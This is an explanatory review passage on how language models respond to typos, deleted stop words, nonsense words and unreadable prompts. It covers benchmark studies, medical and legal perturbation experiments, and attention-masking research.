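The figures are also imprecise. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the word-level drop ranged from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These ranges overlap too much to show which model handles noisy text better.

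### Typos and missing stop words

The appendix separates the word-level edits.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 |
| Stop words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.99 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

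Runs of spaces lowered Opus's score by 6.49 points, even though they don't change the words. Typos and missing stop words each lowered it by a little over four points. For all four models in the table, deleting stop words lowered scores about as much as typos did, or somewhat less.

Ten of the 15 edits each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. One of them, putting spaces around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. Such uniform losses suggest that something besides the edits lowered GPT-5's score in those runs, perhaps a change of settings between batches. If so, the harmless-looking edits are a better baseline than the unedited questions. Compared with its score with spaces around punctuation, GPT-5 scored 5.6 points lower with typos and 4.7 points lower with missing stop words, which is close to the results for Opus.

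The typos Romanou and colleagues used were much heavier than ordinary typing errors. They affected about half the words, and each character in those words had a 50% chance of an error. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 10% of words, and Qwen3.5-9B's arithmetic score fell by about 14 points. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations and mathematical expressions, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

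Worked examples helped a little with missing stop words. All six open models lost less from the deletion when the prompt included examples, with Llama 3.3 70B's loss falling from 7.0 points to 5.1 and Qwen3-32B's from 5.1 to 3.6. Examples helped much more when Gu and colleagues deleted stop words from task definitions. The difference makes sense, because examples can show a model what the task is but can't replace words missing from the question.

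Some of the loss may come from questions that no longer had a clear answer, though these seem to have been rare. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos, missing stop words, or merged or split words, and it flagged five as having lost crucial information. In the failures they describe, an edit had broken up "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that related two quantities.

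Three experts also checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's on 94% of it. Because GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the mismatches must be questions where the experts thought crucial information had been lost. If they were right, and 6% of all the questions had this problem, Opus would lose about three points by going from 79% accuracy to guessing on those questions. That is most of its loss from typos or missing stop words.

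### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to separate two reasons why a model gets some answers right and others wrong. Some questions are hard for it however anyone words them, and on others the answer depends on the wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of it. The total variance then splits into two parts:

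$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first part is how much the model's average score differs between questions. The second is how much its score differs between versions of the same question. A model's "brittleness" is the second part's share of the total.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every version, gets 20 wrong in every version, and gets the other 20 right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last 20 questions vary between versions, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average over all 100 questions is 0.05. The brittleness is 0.05 / 0.21, or 24%.

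Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. This share can be high even when rewording changes few answers, because a strong model has little variance of any kind and a few unstable answers can make up most of it. If a model always got 95 questions right and got the other five right in half the versions, its brittleness, the share of variance due to wording, would be 51%.

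Guessing can also produce a high share of variance attributed to wording. If a model guesses afresh on each version of a question, it will get some versions right and others wrong, and the formula attributes nearly all of that variation to wording. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models have reached a similar level on these tests, so noise is the main thing separating them. For the smaller models on GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

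The share attributed to wording is an upper bound because each model answered each version only once. Random variation between runs of the same prompt is therefore counted as an effect of the edit. The full formula has a third term for this variation, which the researchers assumed to be negligible. That assumption is safer for Opus, which they ran at temperature 0, than for models whose answers vary more between runs. The share also depends on the edits they chose, and harsher edits would raise it for every model.

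The lack of repeated runs also affects the comparison of models. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that includes swaps between models with almost equal scores. Some of these rankings might have changed if the researchers had rerun the original questions.

### Harmless edits in *perturber*

*perturber* includes twelve hand-picked examples in which an edit changed an answer from right to wrong, three for each of four kinds of edit. The questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the edits left the answer options unchanged. The table shows the average change in accuracy over all 1,172 questions, which is better evidence than the examples.

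| Edit | Example | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic typos | "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | −2.30 points |
| Repeated letters | "How areeee sedimentary rocksss made?" | −1.88 |
| Confusable words | "Which off the following…" | −0.85 |
| Doubled spaces | An extra space between some words | −0.34 |

These losses are small, but many more answers changed. Swapping confusable words such as "of" and "off" changed around 50 answers for each model, or about 4%, whereas a net loss of 0.85 points is only ten questions. If every change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, a typical model got about 30 questions newly wrong and 20 newly right. One example question asks which option is not a form of precipitation. The model correctly chose wind, but it chose snow when "off" replaced "of". It may have stopped acting on the "NOT", although the edit didn't change that word.

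*perturber* also includes a more careful way to delete stop words that keeps question words, negations and words that carry logic. None of the twelve flips came from this edit, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for it. Comparing it with an ordinary stop list on the same questions would show how much of the damage comes from deleting a few key task words.

The check on meaning is weaker here than in *Brittlebench*. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 74% of the word-level edits, but that figure comes from only six texts. The judge could also be too lenient, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

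### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the sensitivity found in such studies comes from rigid scoring. Some scoring programs search the reply for an answer in a fixed format. Others use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options without letting it write a reply. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a different form.

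To test this, they gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that varied the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the requested answer format. One template requires the reply "I have chosen option" followed by the model's choice. A model that follows this instruction will probably start with "I", so the probability of a bare letter at the start of the reply is weak evidence of which option it would choose.

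Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, shows the effect clearly. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores. This must be a misprint, because 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least three points.)

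The rankings of the models also became steadier. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template ranks the models identically, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The judge need not be a language model, since a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally steady rankings on mathematics problems.

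*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) offers some later support. It describes a method that scores several paraphrases of each answer option and keeps the most probable one, so that a model isn't penalised for giving one phrasing a low probability. On the two ARC tests, the method narrowed the score gaps between versions of a test, such as English and Spanish, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This is much smaller than the effect on Gemma 2, but it comes from comparing translations rather than templates with different labels and answer formats.

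The evidence that models themselves are stable is weaker. Hua and colleagues had three people, rather than a scoring program, mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions. On the rest, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. For GPQA, that share was nearly half. The average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a strict score for reliable answers alongside the average.

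Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or deleted words, so their results don't establish what happened in *Brittlebench*. But *Brittlebench*'s scoring program accepted only answers inside a particular tag, and several results suggest that it missed many replies. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, and 10.7% when the prompt also had worked examples, both below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Padding the prompt lowered the model's score by 21.6 points, the largest average drop among the tests without examples. Much of that drop is therefore probably due to missing tags, much like the unreadable answers in *CAVEWOMAN*.

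A separate test on GSM8K has the same weakness. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the unedited problems, although it answered 95 of 100 correctly in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Added context raised its score to 65.6%. A persona or an emotional appeal is unlikely to make a model that much better at arithmetic, but it could easily change how the model sets out its answer.

Missing answers may also account for part of the losses from typos and dropped stop words. Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning step by step protects Opus 4.5 from typos, missing stop words and runs of spaces, and left out questions where they couldn't extract an answer. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. Reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points. In the main results, the same three edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6%.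 The two averages may weight the benchmarks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the real loss without reasoning is nearer three points than five.

Scoring can't explain that remaining loss, since it comes from readable answers. It also can't explain the drop on HumanEval, which tests programs by running them. With word-level edits, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged text into their code, writing "numbe r" where the name was "number". Programs with such errors fail even when their logic is right, so the drop shows little about whether the models understood the task.

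The flips in *perturber* are harder to classify. They come from log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues criticise, but the options and answer format stayed the same, so there was no mismatch like the one that distorted Gemma 2's scores. The model did rank the options differently after the edit, but it might still have written the right answer if the researchers had let it reply.

### Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

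In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied writing more like that of real users and used a language model to read the replies. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, attached to summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. After removing cases where gender was medically relevant, they edited each message in nine ways and gave it to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The models had to decide whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

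MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that all nine kinds of edit made advice to self-manage 7 to 9% more common. In the paper by Gourabathina and colleagues, that range is how often the advice about self-management changed in either direction, and the increase in advice to self-manage is about 5%.

The table gives the figures for each edit separately, in percentage points. The researchers asked about every message three times and subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original message, so run-to-run variation shouldn't account for these figures.

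| Edit | Advice on self-management changed | Changed to self-management | Wrongly changed to self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
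| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as swapping the patient's gender did, but they didn't clearly push it towards self-management. The one-point increase could be due to chance, so most of the extra changes must have been towards advising patients not to manage at home. The last column does show a small but significant rise in wrong advice to stay at home after typos. It uses only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the column before it.

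Colourful language, with words like "wow" and "really", had the largest effect on every measure in the table. The tone edits are harder to interpret than the typos. Llama 3 8B wrote them, and was told to use words like "possibly" and "maybe" in the uncertain version. "Possibly short of breath" means something slightly different from "short of breath", and a careful doctor might respond differently. The authors checked these edits themselves, whereas in *Sense and Sensitivity* clinicians judged both versions of each case.

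After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, because errors in one direction offset those in the other. But wrongly telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home is far more dangerous than recommending an unnecessary appointment.

In a second experiment, the same four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, either from a written description or through a simulated conversation. All seven edits tested lowered accuracy, by between 5.2 and 9.1 points. Typos lowered it by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. Strangely, typing in lower case, adding exclamation marks and changing "he" to "she" all had about the same effect. As with GPT-5 in *Brittlebench*, something common to all the edited runs may have lowered the scores.

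### Medical students and models on the same cases

A doctor might also give different advice when a message changes tone. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 36 medical students and four models the three treatment questions. They used 800 texts made from 200 original cases. The edits introduced no typos, but changed the patient's gender or tone, or turned the case into a conversation or a summary.

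The researchers conclude that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people. To measure consistency, they used the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* is the answer to the original text and *b* is the answer to the edited one. Mutual information is high when knowing one answer helps predict the other. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison.

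This measure understates the consistency of a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If a model advises against self-management in every case, before and after the edit, its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models almost never recommended self-management, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. If the rates were 2% and 39%, for example, perfect consistency would give the models only 0.14 bits of mutual information and the students 0.96. The result could therefore arise even if the models changed their answers less often than the students did.

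For conversations and summaries, the researchers counted changed answers directly, and the students' answers changed more, by about 20 percentage points. But no student saw two versions of the same case, so these changes include considerable ordinary disagreement between students. Summaries did shift the students' advice in a consistent direction, with over 30% more recommendations to self-manage, possibly because the summaries left out or played down symptoms.

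MIT News also reported that follow-up work found the edits in the patient-message study don't affect human clinicians' accuracy. If that work is *MedPerturb*, it doesn't support the claim, because it measured whether people changed their answers rather than whether they were right. It also can't show how clinicians handle typos.

### Typos in legal questions

People without a lawyer often have to describe a legal problem in their own words. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models would help them, because lawyers have already tidied up the questions. To illustrate this, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law exams, and put a typo in every fourth, third or second word. They tested three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

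Accuracy generally fell as typos became more frequent, though not always steadily, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin present the results only as a graph and draw no firm conclusions from them. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so the changes in ranking could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1-nano detected the errors in several cases, beginning its replies with "Likely a typo" although the prompt asked only for an answer.

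Unlike most experiments on misspelling, Lou and Shin's damaged part of the instruction. They left the benchmark's general directions alone, but in their published example the request to select the statements that "do not apply" became "do nt apply", which a reader can easily recover. Another typo in the same question is more troublesome. The phrase "on demand of Katrina", describing why someone values a property, became "no demand fo Katrina", and a spell-checker would catch "fo" but not "no".

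## Replacing content words with nonsense

Deleting stop words keeps the words that name things and removes much of the grammar. Some researchers do the reverse, keeping the function words, word endings and word order but replacing the content words with invented ones. The instruction about French cities might then read "Glarn the three whurpest throses in Splisk that are not on the scrill." A reader can still tell that someone wants three things of one kind, that these should rank first by some measure, and that things on the scrill don't count. But the reader can't tell whether to list large cities or old castles.

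Researchers call such text Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and have long used it to study grammar without meaning. According to *From Language to Language-ish* (2020), psycholinguists widely accept that Jabberwocky has no word meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used invented words to test whether methods for finding grammar inside language models actually do so. Experiments from 2026 challenge the assumption that Jabberwocky has no word meaning, at least for long texts, because some models can recover much of the original content.

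### "He dwushed a ghanc zawk"

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, asked models to translate Jabberwocky versions of real texts into ordinary English. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" was translated as "He dragged a spare chair", and the original was "He dragged a second chair".

The sentence alone contains little information. "He" and the ending "-ed" show that a male did something in the past. The "a" and the word order suggest that he did it to a single thing and that "ghanc" describes that thing. Eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book would fit equally well.

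The rest comes from the surrounding passage, although most of its content words are invented too. Just before, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", and the man then moves his own zawk "plonge to hers". There are few objects that people pull up before they sit down and then place next to someone else's. Each use of "zawk" narrows what the others could mean. The passage doesn't determine the meaning of "ghanc", which is why the model wrote "spare" instead of "second".

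Sometimes the structure preserves the events of a story but not its subject. One text was a Reddit post about whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, is safe to eat raw. The translation was about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It still described two partners who bought a product because it was next to similar ones, tried it at home, and worried after reading about it. With a hint about the Netherlands, the translation was about smoked beef, which is closer to the original subject.

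### Scores on 150 passages

These examples were hand-picked. *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) measured how well the method works on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens each. A program kept the stop words, numerals, punctuation and capital letters. It replaced the stems of the remaining words but kept their endings, so "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". Each replaced word had the same substitute throughout a passage. The researchers chose invented strings that resemble few real English words.

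They tested several models but report detailed results only for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro did better in the tests they could run. Instruction-tuned models that don't reason first did badly, and base models, which have had no instruction tuning, couldn't do the task. A base model may still have learned something from the structure and failed only because it didn't follow the request to translate.

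To score a translation *T*, Lupyan and Yang compared its overall meaning with that of the original *O*, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers. They also compared it with a random original from the same genre, since a bland translation might resemble any podcast or screenplay. The difference shows how specific the translation was:

$$\text{sim}(T, O) - \text{sim}(T, O_{\text{random}}) = 0.59 - 0.43 = 0.16$$

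The translations were therefore clearly better than generic text, but 0.59 is hard to interpret because, as Lupyan and Yang acknowledge, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can get the same mid-range score as one with the wrong gist and some right details. In one of their examples, the original sentence describes an old mare grazing on a hillside. With the rest of the passage as context, the model's translation scored 0.64, even though it was about a young person who "was playing, running quickly about" and mentioned no horse, pasture or grass.

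The model was also better at recovering common words than rare ones. "Thank", "think", "know" and "want" were among the ten it translated best. Some of its success must come from guessing words that are likely in almost any text.

### Did the models already know the passages?

GPT-5.1's best translation, which scored 0.99, was of an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, a book it had certainly seen in training. To test whether recovery depends on memory, Lupyan and Yang compared nine texts from sources such as Wikipedia with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with nine pairs the study could easily have missed a real difference. The essays still scored well, so the model doesn't need to have seen the exact text to translate it well.

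The model may need to know the subject, however. One essay begins by introducing Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment with his spouse. In the nonsense version he is "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", which the model translates as "Chow", a name it couldn't have worked out from grammar. Chow Mo-wan is the hero of *In the Mood for Love*, a famous film. Although the essay was new to the model, it almost certainly recognised the plot, perhaps with help from the hyphen in the name.

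The replacement method also reveals some of the original spelling. In the nonsense version, Chow "sproles into an ghitch flount". The program left "an" unchanged, which shows that the missing word begins with a vowel sound, as "apartment" does.

### Removing more of the structure

Lupyan and Yang then removed further clues, and scores fell when they also replaced auxiliary verbs with nonsense, and when they replaced both auxiliaries and prepositions. Scores also fell when they simplified the punctuation, or put the text in lower case and removed the numerals. Passages with a higher share of stop words were easier to recover, which suggests that these words carry useful information, but such passages also leave fewer words to guess.

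Replacing every content word with "BLANK" and keeping only endings, as in "BLANKed", gave the same average score as using invented words. This was surprising because "BLANK" hides which words repeat, and repetition had helped with "zawk". Individual passages varied more, though, and some became unrecoverable.

Invented words may do harm that cancels out the benefit of repetition. In *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, Waal and Cassani found that models represent even unfamiliar strings as somewhat pleasant or unpleasant, so a nonsense word can suggest the wrong meaning. "BLANK" can't mislead a model in this way. Its success also shows that models don't depend on hints in the spelling of invented words.

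In one passage with only blanks, Gemini 3 Pro worked out that the subject was federal law overriding state law. It also correctly named Massachusetts, although nothing in the text distinguishes that state from the others. But it translated a passage about labels on hearing aids as one about cigarette packages. Gemini may have drawn on a real dispute over tobacco advertising in Massachusetts.

It is also impossible to tell from the blanks which law overrides which, because a passage in which state law overrides federal law could have the same blanks. Gemini got the relation right because it had learned how American law works in training, and it would presumably have given the same answer if the relation in the original had been reversed.

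### Instructions that people can't read

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied text that looks even less like English. A program searched for strings that two small models could turn back into a given sentence. One string stands for a problem in which Carly collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14. It contains "seastar", "collected", "starfish", "arms" and all three numbers, out of order and mixed with bits of code and foreign words.

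Unlike Jabberwocky, these strings keep many content words but destroy the grammar. Duan and colleagues asked five other models ordinary questions about the strings. Some questions were about invented companies and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
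|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Original words shuffled, with exclamation marks added | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 54% |

They also trained three base models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The instructions took one of four forms, while the answers stayed in normal English. Another model compared the replies and preferred those from models trained on unreadable instructions to those from models trained on natural ones 49.7% of the time, practically a tie. The next table gives scores on a mixture of standard benchmarks.

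| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Empty | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The two smaller models lost only two to four points with empty instructions, so their benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much they understood. The evidence is much better for Llama 3 70B, which lost 13 points with empty instructions and only about one with unreadable ones, so it must have learned something from the strings. But the benchmark questions were in normal English, so these scores don't measure how well a model carries out an unreadable instruction.

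Duan and colleagues think that models filter out noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. When they deleted tokens one at a time, losing an original word usually changed the model's internal state more than losing a noise token. When they barred the original words from the search, the resulting strings worked much less well.

Filtering can't be the whole explanation, though. The shuffled texts contain all the original words and very little noise, but accuracy on arithmetic was only half as high. The search must have preserved some information about how the words fit together, either in their order or in the apparent noise. The strings also don't show that grammar is unimportant, since the models still lost 34 points on arithmetic. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive to broken grammar than small ones as long as the content is coherent,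 which fits the largest Llama's strong results.

### Writing in invented variants of English

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models to write unusual language instead of reading it. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 phrase for a system that strings words together by how they usually combine, without regard to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and designed the rules so that correct answers would look very different from normal text. They argue that if a model still followed the rules, the meaning of the instruction would explain its output better than familiar word patterns would.

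The first results cover only some of the 14 rules, those about stories, extra verbs and translation. They include 50 attempts per rule from each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 with and without reasoning.

For the stories, the researchers used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt asked for an ordinary story, another listed the pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and a third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, excluding other material in the replies.

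| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, pairs listed | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

This shows that models don't simply repeat whatever appears in a prompt. They might still follow a simple rule, such as using listed symbols whenever a prompt asks for text made of them. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts also differed in other ways. A stricter test would use one prompt and change only "use these pairs" to "avoid these pairs". Llama, the only base model, used the pairs about as rarely in the third condition as in the second.

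In the verb task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". A second version required the added verb to be unrelated to the first and feel random. With this version, every model's verb pairs were less similar in meaning. Nearby verbs in English are usually related, so the models were moving away from a familiar pattern. However, they also marked fewer verbs correctly. The scoring compared each marked verb with the nearest other verb, so misplaced verbs could account for some of the drop in similarity.

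The translation tasks are the strongest evidence. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past in the first invented language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. All five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but this is easy to do because the answer shares letters with the prompt and copying would help. The other task prevents this by requiring an answer in digits and punctuation that don't appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

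Qwen sometimes matched an answer key exactly in tasks with about 15 or more requirements, which copying and common word combinations can't plausibly explain. So some models can follow the meaning of an unfamiliar instruction, but the best evidence comes mainly from one model that reasons before it answers.

### Pattern matching or meaning?

Zimmerman and colleagues concede that everything in their study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas go further and argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. They compare recovering the meaning of Jabberwocky text to how people read a blurred word once they see it in a sentence.

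People can also infer some meaning from nonsense words, though less than the models can. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story in Jabberwocky. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of the people who hadn't read the story chose it.

One explanation is that the models find familiar text that fits the pattern of small words and fill in the most likely details. The *Great Expectations* excerpt, Chow's name and the law in Massachusetts all support this. The other is that sentence patterns carry meaning of their own, and models combine many of them to work out what a new text is about. The chair is a better example of this, since it comes from an unpublished text and the clues are in the passage. If words get their meaning from their relationships to other words, as *Agentic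 Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, a text that keeps many of those relationships should keep some of its meaning.

Studies of models' internals give the second reading some support. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the parts of a model that process English grammar also process it in sentences made of invented words. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) put random real words into sentence patterns, as in "She traded her the epicenter", and found that the models' representation of the verb still reflected the meaning of the pattern, in this case giving. However, a general idea of giving is much less specific than a detail like a spare chair.

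Not everyone thinks the dispute matters. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a critical reply to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, that models transform text rather than write it, and that the human-written prompt determines how good the result is. The prompt did matter in Lupyan and Yang's experiment, where they told the model that nonsense had replaced real words and asked it to guess specific meanings instead of writing "something" or "someone".

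The two readings may also be compatible. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a pattern in language can be real and explain something even if it doesn't correspond to any single mechanism. Experiments then can't fully settle whether using such patterns amounts to understanding, because the answer depends partly on how understanding is defined.

An experiment could still show whether a model follows the relations in a text or replaces them with familiar ones. The nonsense version of the legal passage says that "sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint", where "phlaint" means law. Researchers could tell the model that "sprarb" means "city" and "strith" means "country". A faithful translation would then say that city law has priority over any country's law, which is false. A model that kept this claim would be using the structure of the passage, while a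 model that put the country's law first would be relying on what it already knows. Some models might well do the latter, since a third of programs in Ismailov and Asanova's coding experiment still solved the familiar problem after a key word had changed.

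## What stop words carry inside the model

Apart from their role in grammar, function words may also matter to a model because their representations carry information from other tokens. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and attention adds information from other tokens to that list. The representation of "the" or a comma can therefore hold much more than the token's own meaning. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers run it on a complete text and then block its access to some of the representations.

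### Deleting a word and hiding it

Most chat models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "List the three largest cities in France that are not on the coast", the second "the" comes after nearly all the key task words, so its representation could include information about cities, France and the "not". In Yoon and colleagues' negation experiments, for instance, "not" first affected the representations of words like "the capital of".

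Deleting this "the" hardly changes the request. The model never builds a representation of it, but "coast" can still draw on the earlier words directly. If researchers instead let the model read the full sentence and then stop later tokens from attending to "the", those tokens lose access to whatever the model stored there. The answer could get worse, even though the model would have answered well if the word had been deleted from the start.

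Deleting the content word "France" makes the question unanswerable, but hiding it after the model has read the sentence may do little harm, because the later words "that", "are" and "the" may already carry its information.

### Worked examples with parts hidden

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2026) compared the two methods. The prompts contained an instruction, four worked examples and a test item. In one task, the instruction is to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Technology, and each example gives an article after "Article:" and its category after "Answer:".

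The researchers sorted the tokens in the examples into three groups. Template tokens are the fixed parts, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks. Stop-word tokens are common words and punctuation marks that also appear in the instruction, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Content tokens are the rest of each article. The model read everything, but it could not attend to whichever group was hidden while it processed the test item. The instruction and the answers to the examples were always visible.

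The table shows average percentage accuracy on six classification tasks, covering topics, sentiment, question type and whether one sentence follows from another. All the models date from 2023.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stop words hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 65.7 | 37.2 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 38.9 |
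| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Hiding the content lowered scores by at most four points, although content made up about 220 tokens of a typical prompt and each of the other groups only about 50. Bai and colleagues also tried leaving only one group visible, along with the instruction and the answers. Llama 33B then scored 79.2% with the template tokens, 72.3% with the stop words and 47.9% with the content. The researchers conclude that template and stop-word tokens matter most. The evidence is strong for template tokens but weaker for stop words, because Llama 2 7B lost more when the content was hidden than when the stop words were, and Mistral lost about the same either way.

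### How much of the effect comes from line breaks

The stop-word group is also less pure than its name suggests. Line breaks belonged to both the stop-word and the template group, and Bai and colleagues hid them whenever they hid either one. In a further test they kept the line breaks visible. Hiding the stop words then cost no model more than one point, and for Llama 7B the loss shrank from 9.1 points to 0.9. The loss from hiding template tokens also shrank, from 32.7 points to 9.2 for Llama 33B. (A caption describes the line breaks as hidden throughout this test, but hiding stop words would then have been the same experiment as before and given the same scores.)

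The first stop list had only 6 to 12 entries, depending on the task, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test on four models with the much longer list from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. Template tokens remained the most important group, but the difference between stop words and content disappeared, although they report that all their conclusions still hold. Hiding the stop words lowered Llama 33B's score by 2.2 points, and hiding the content lowered it by 1.9. The two losses were also within about a point of each other for the other three models.

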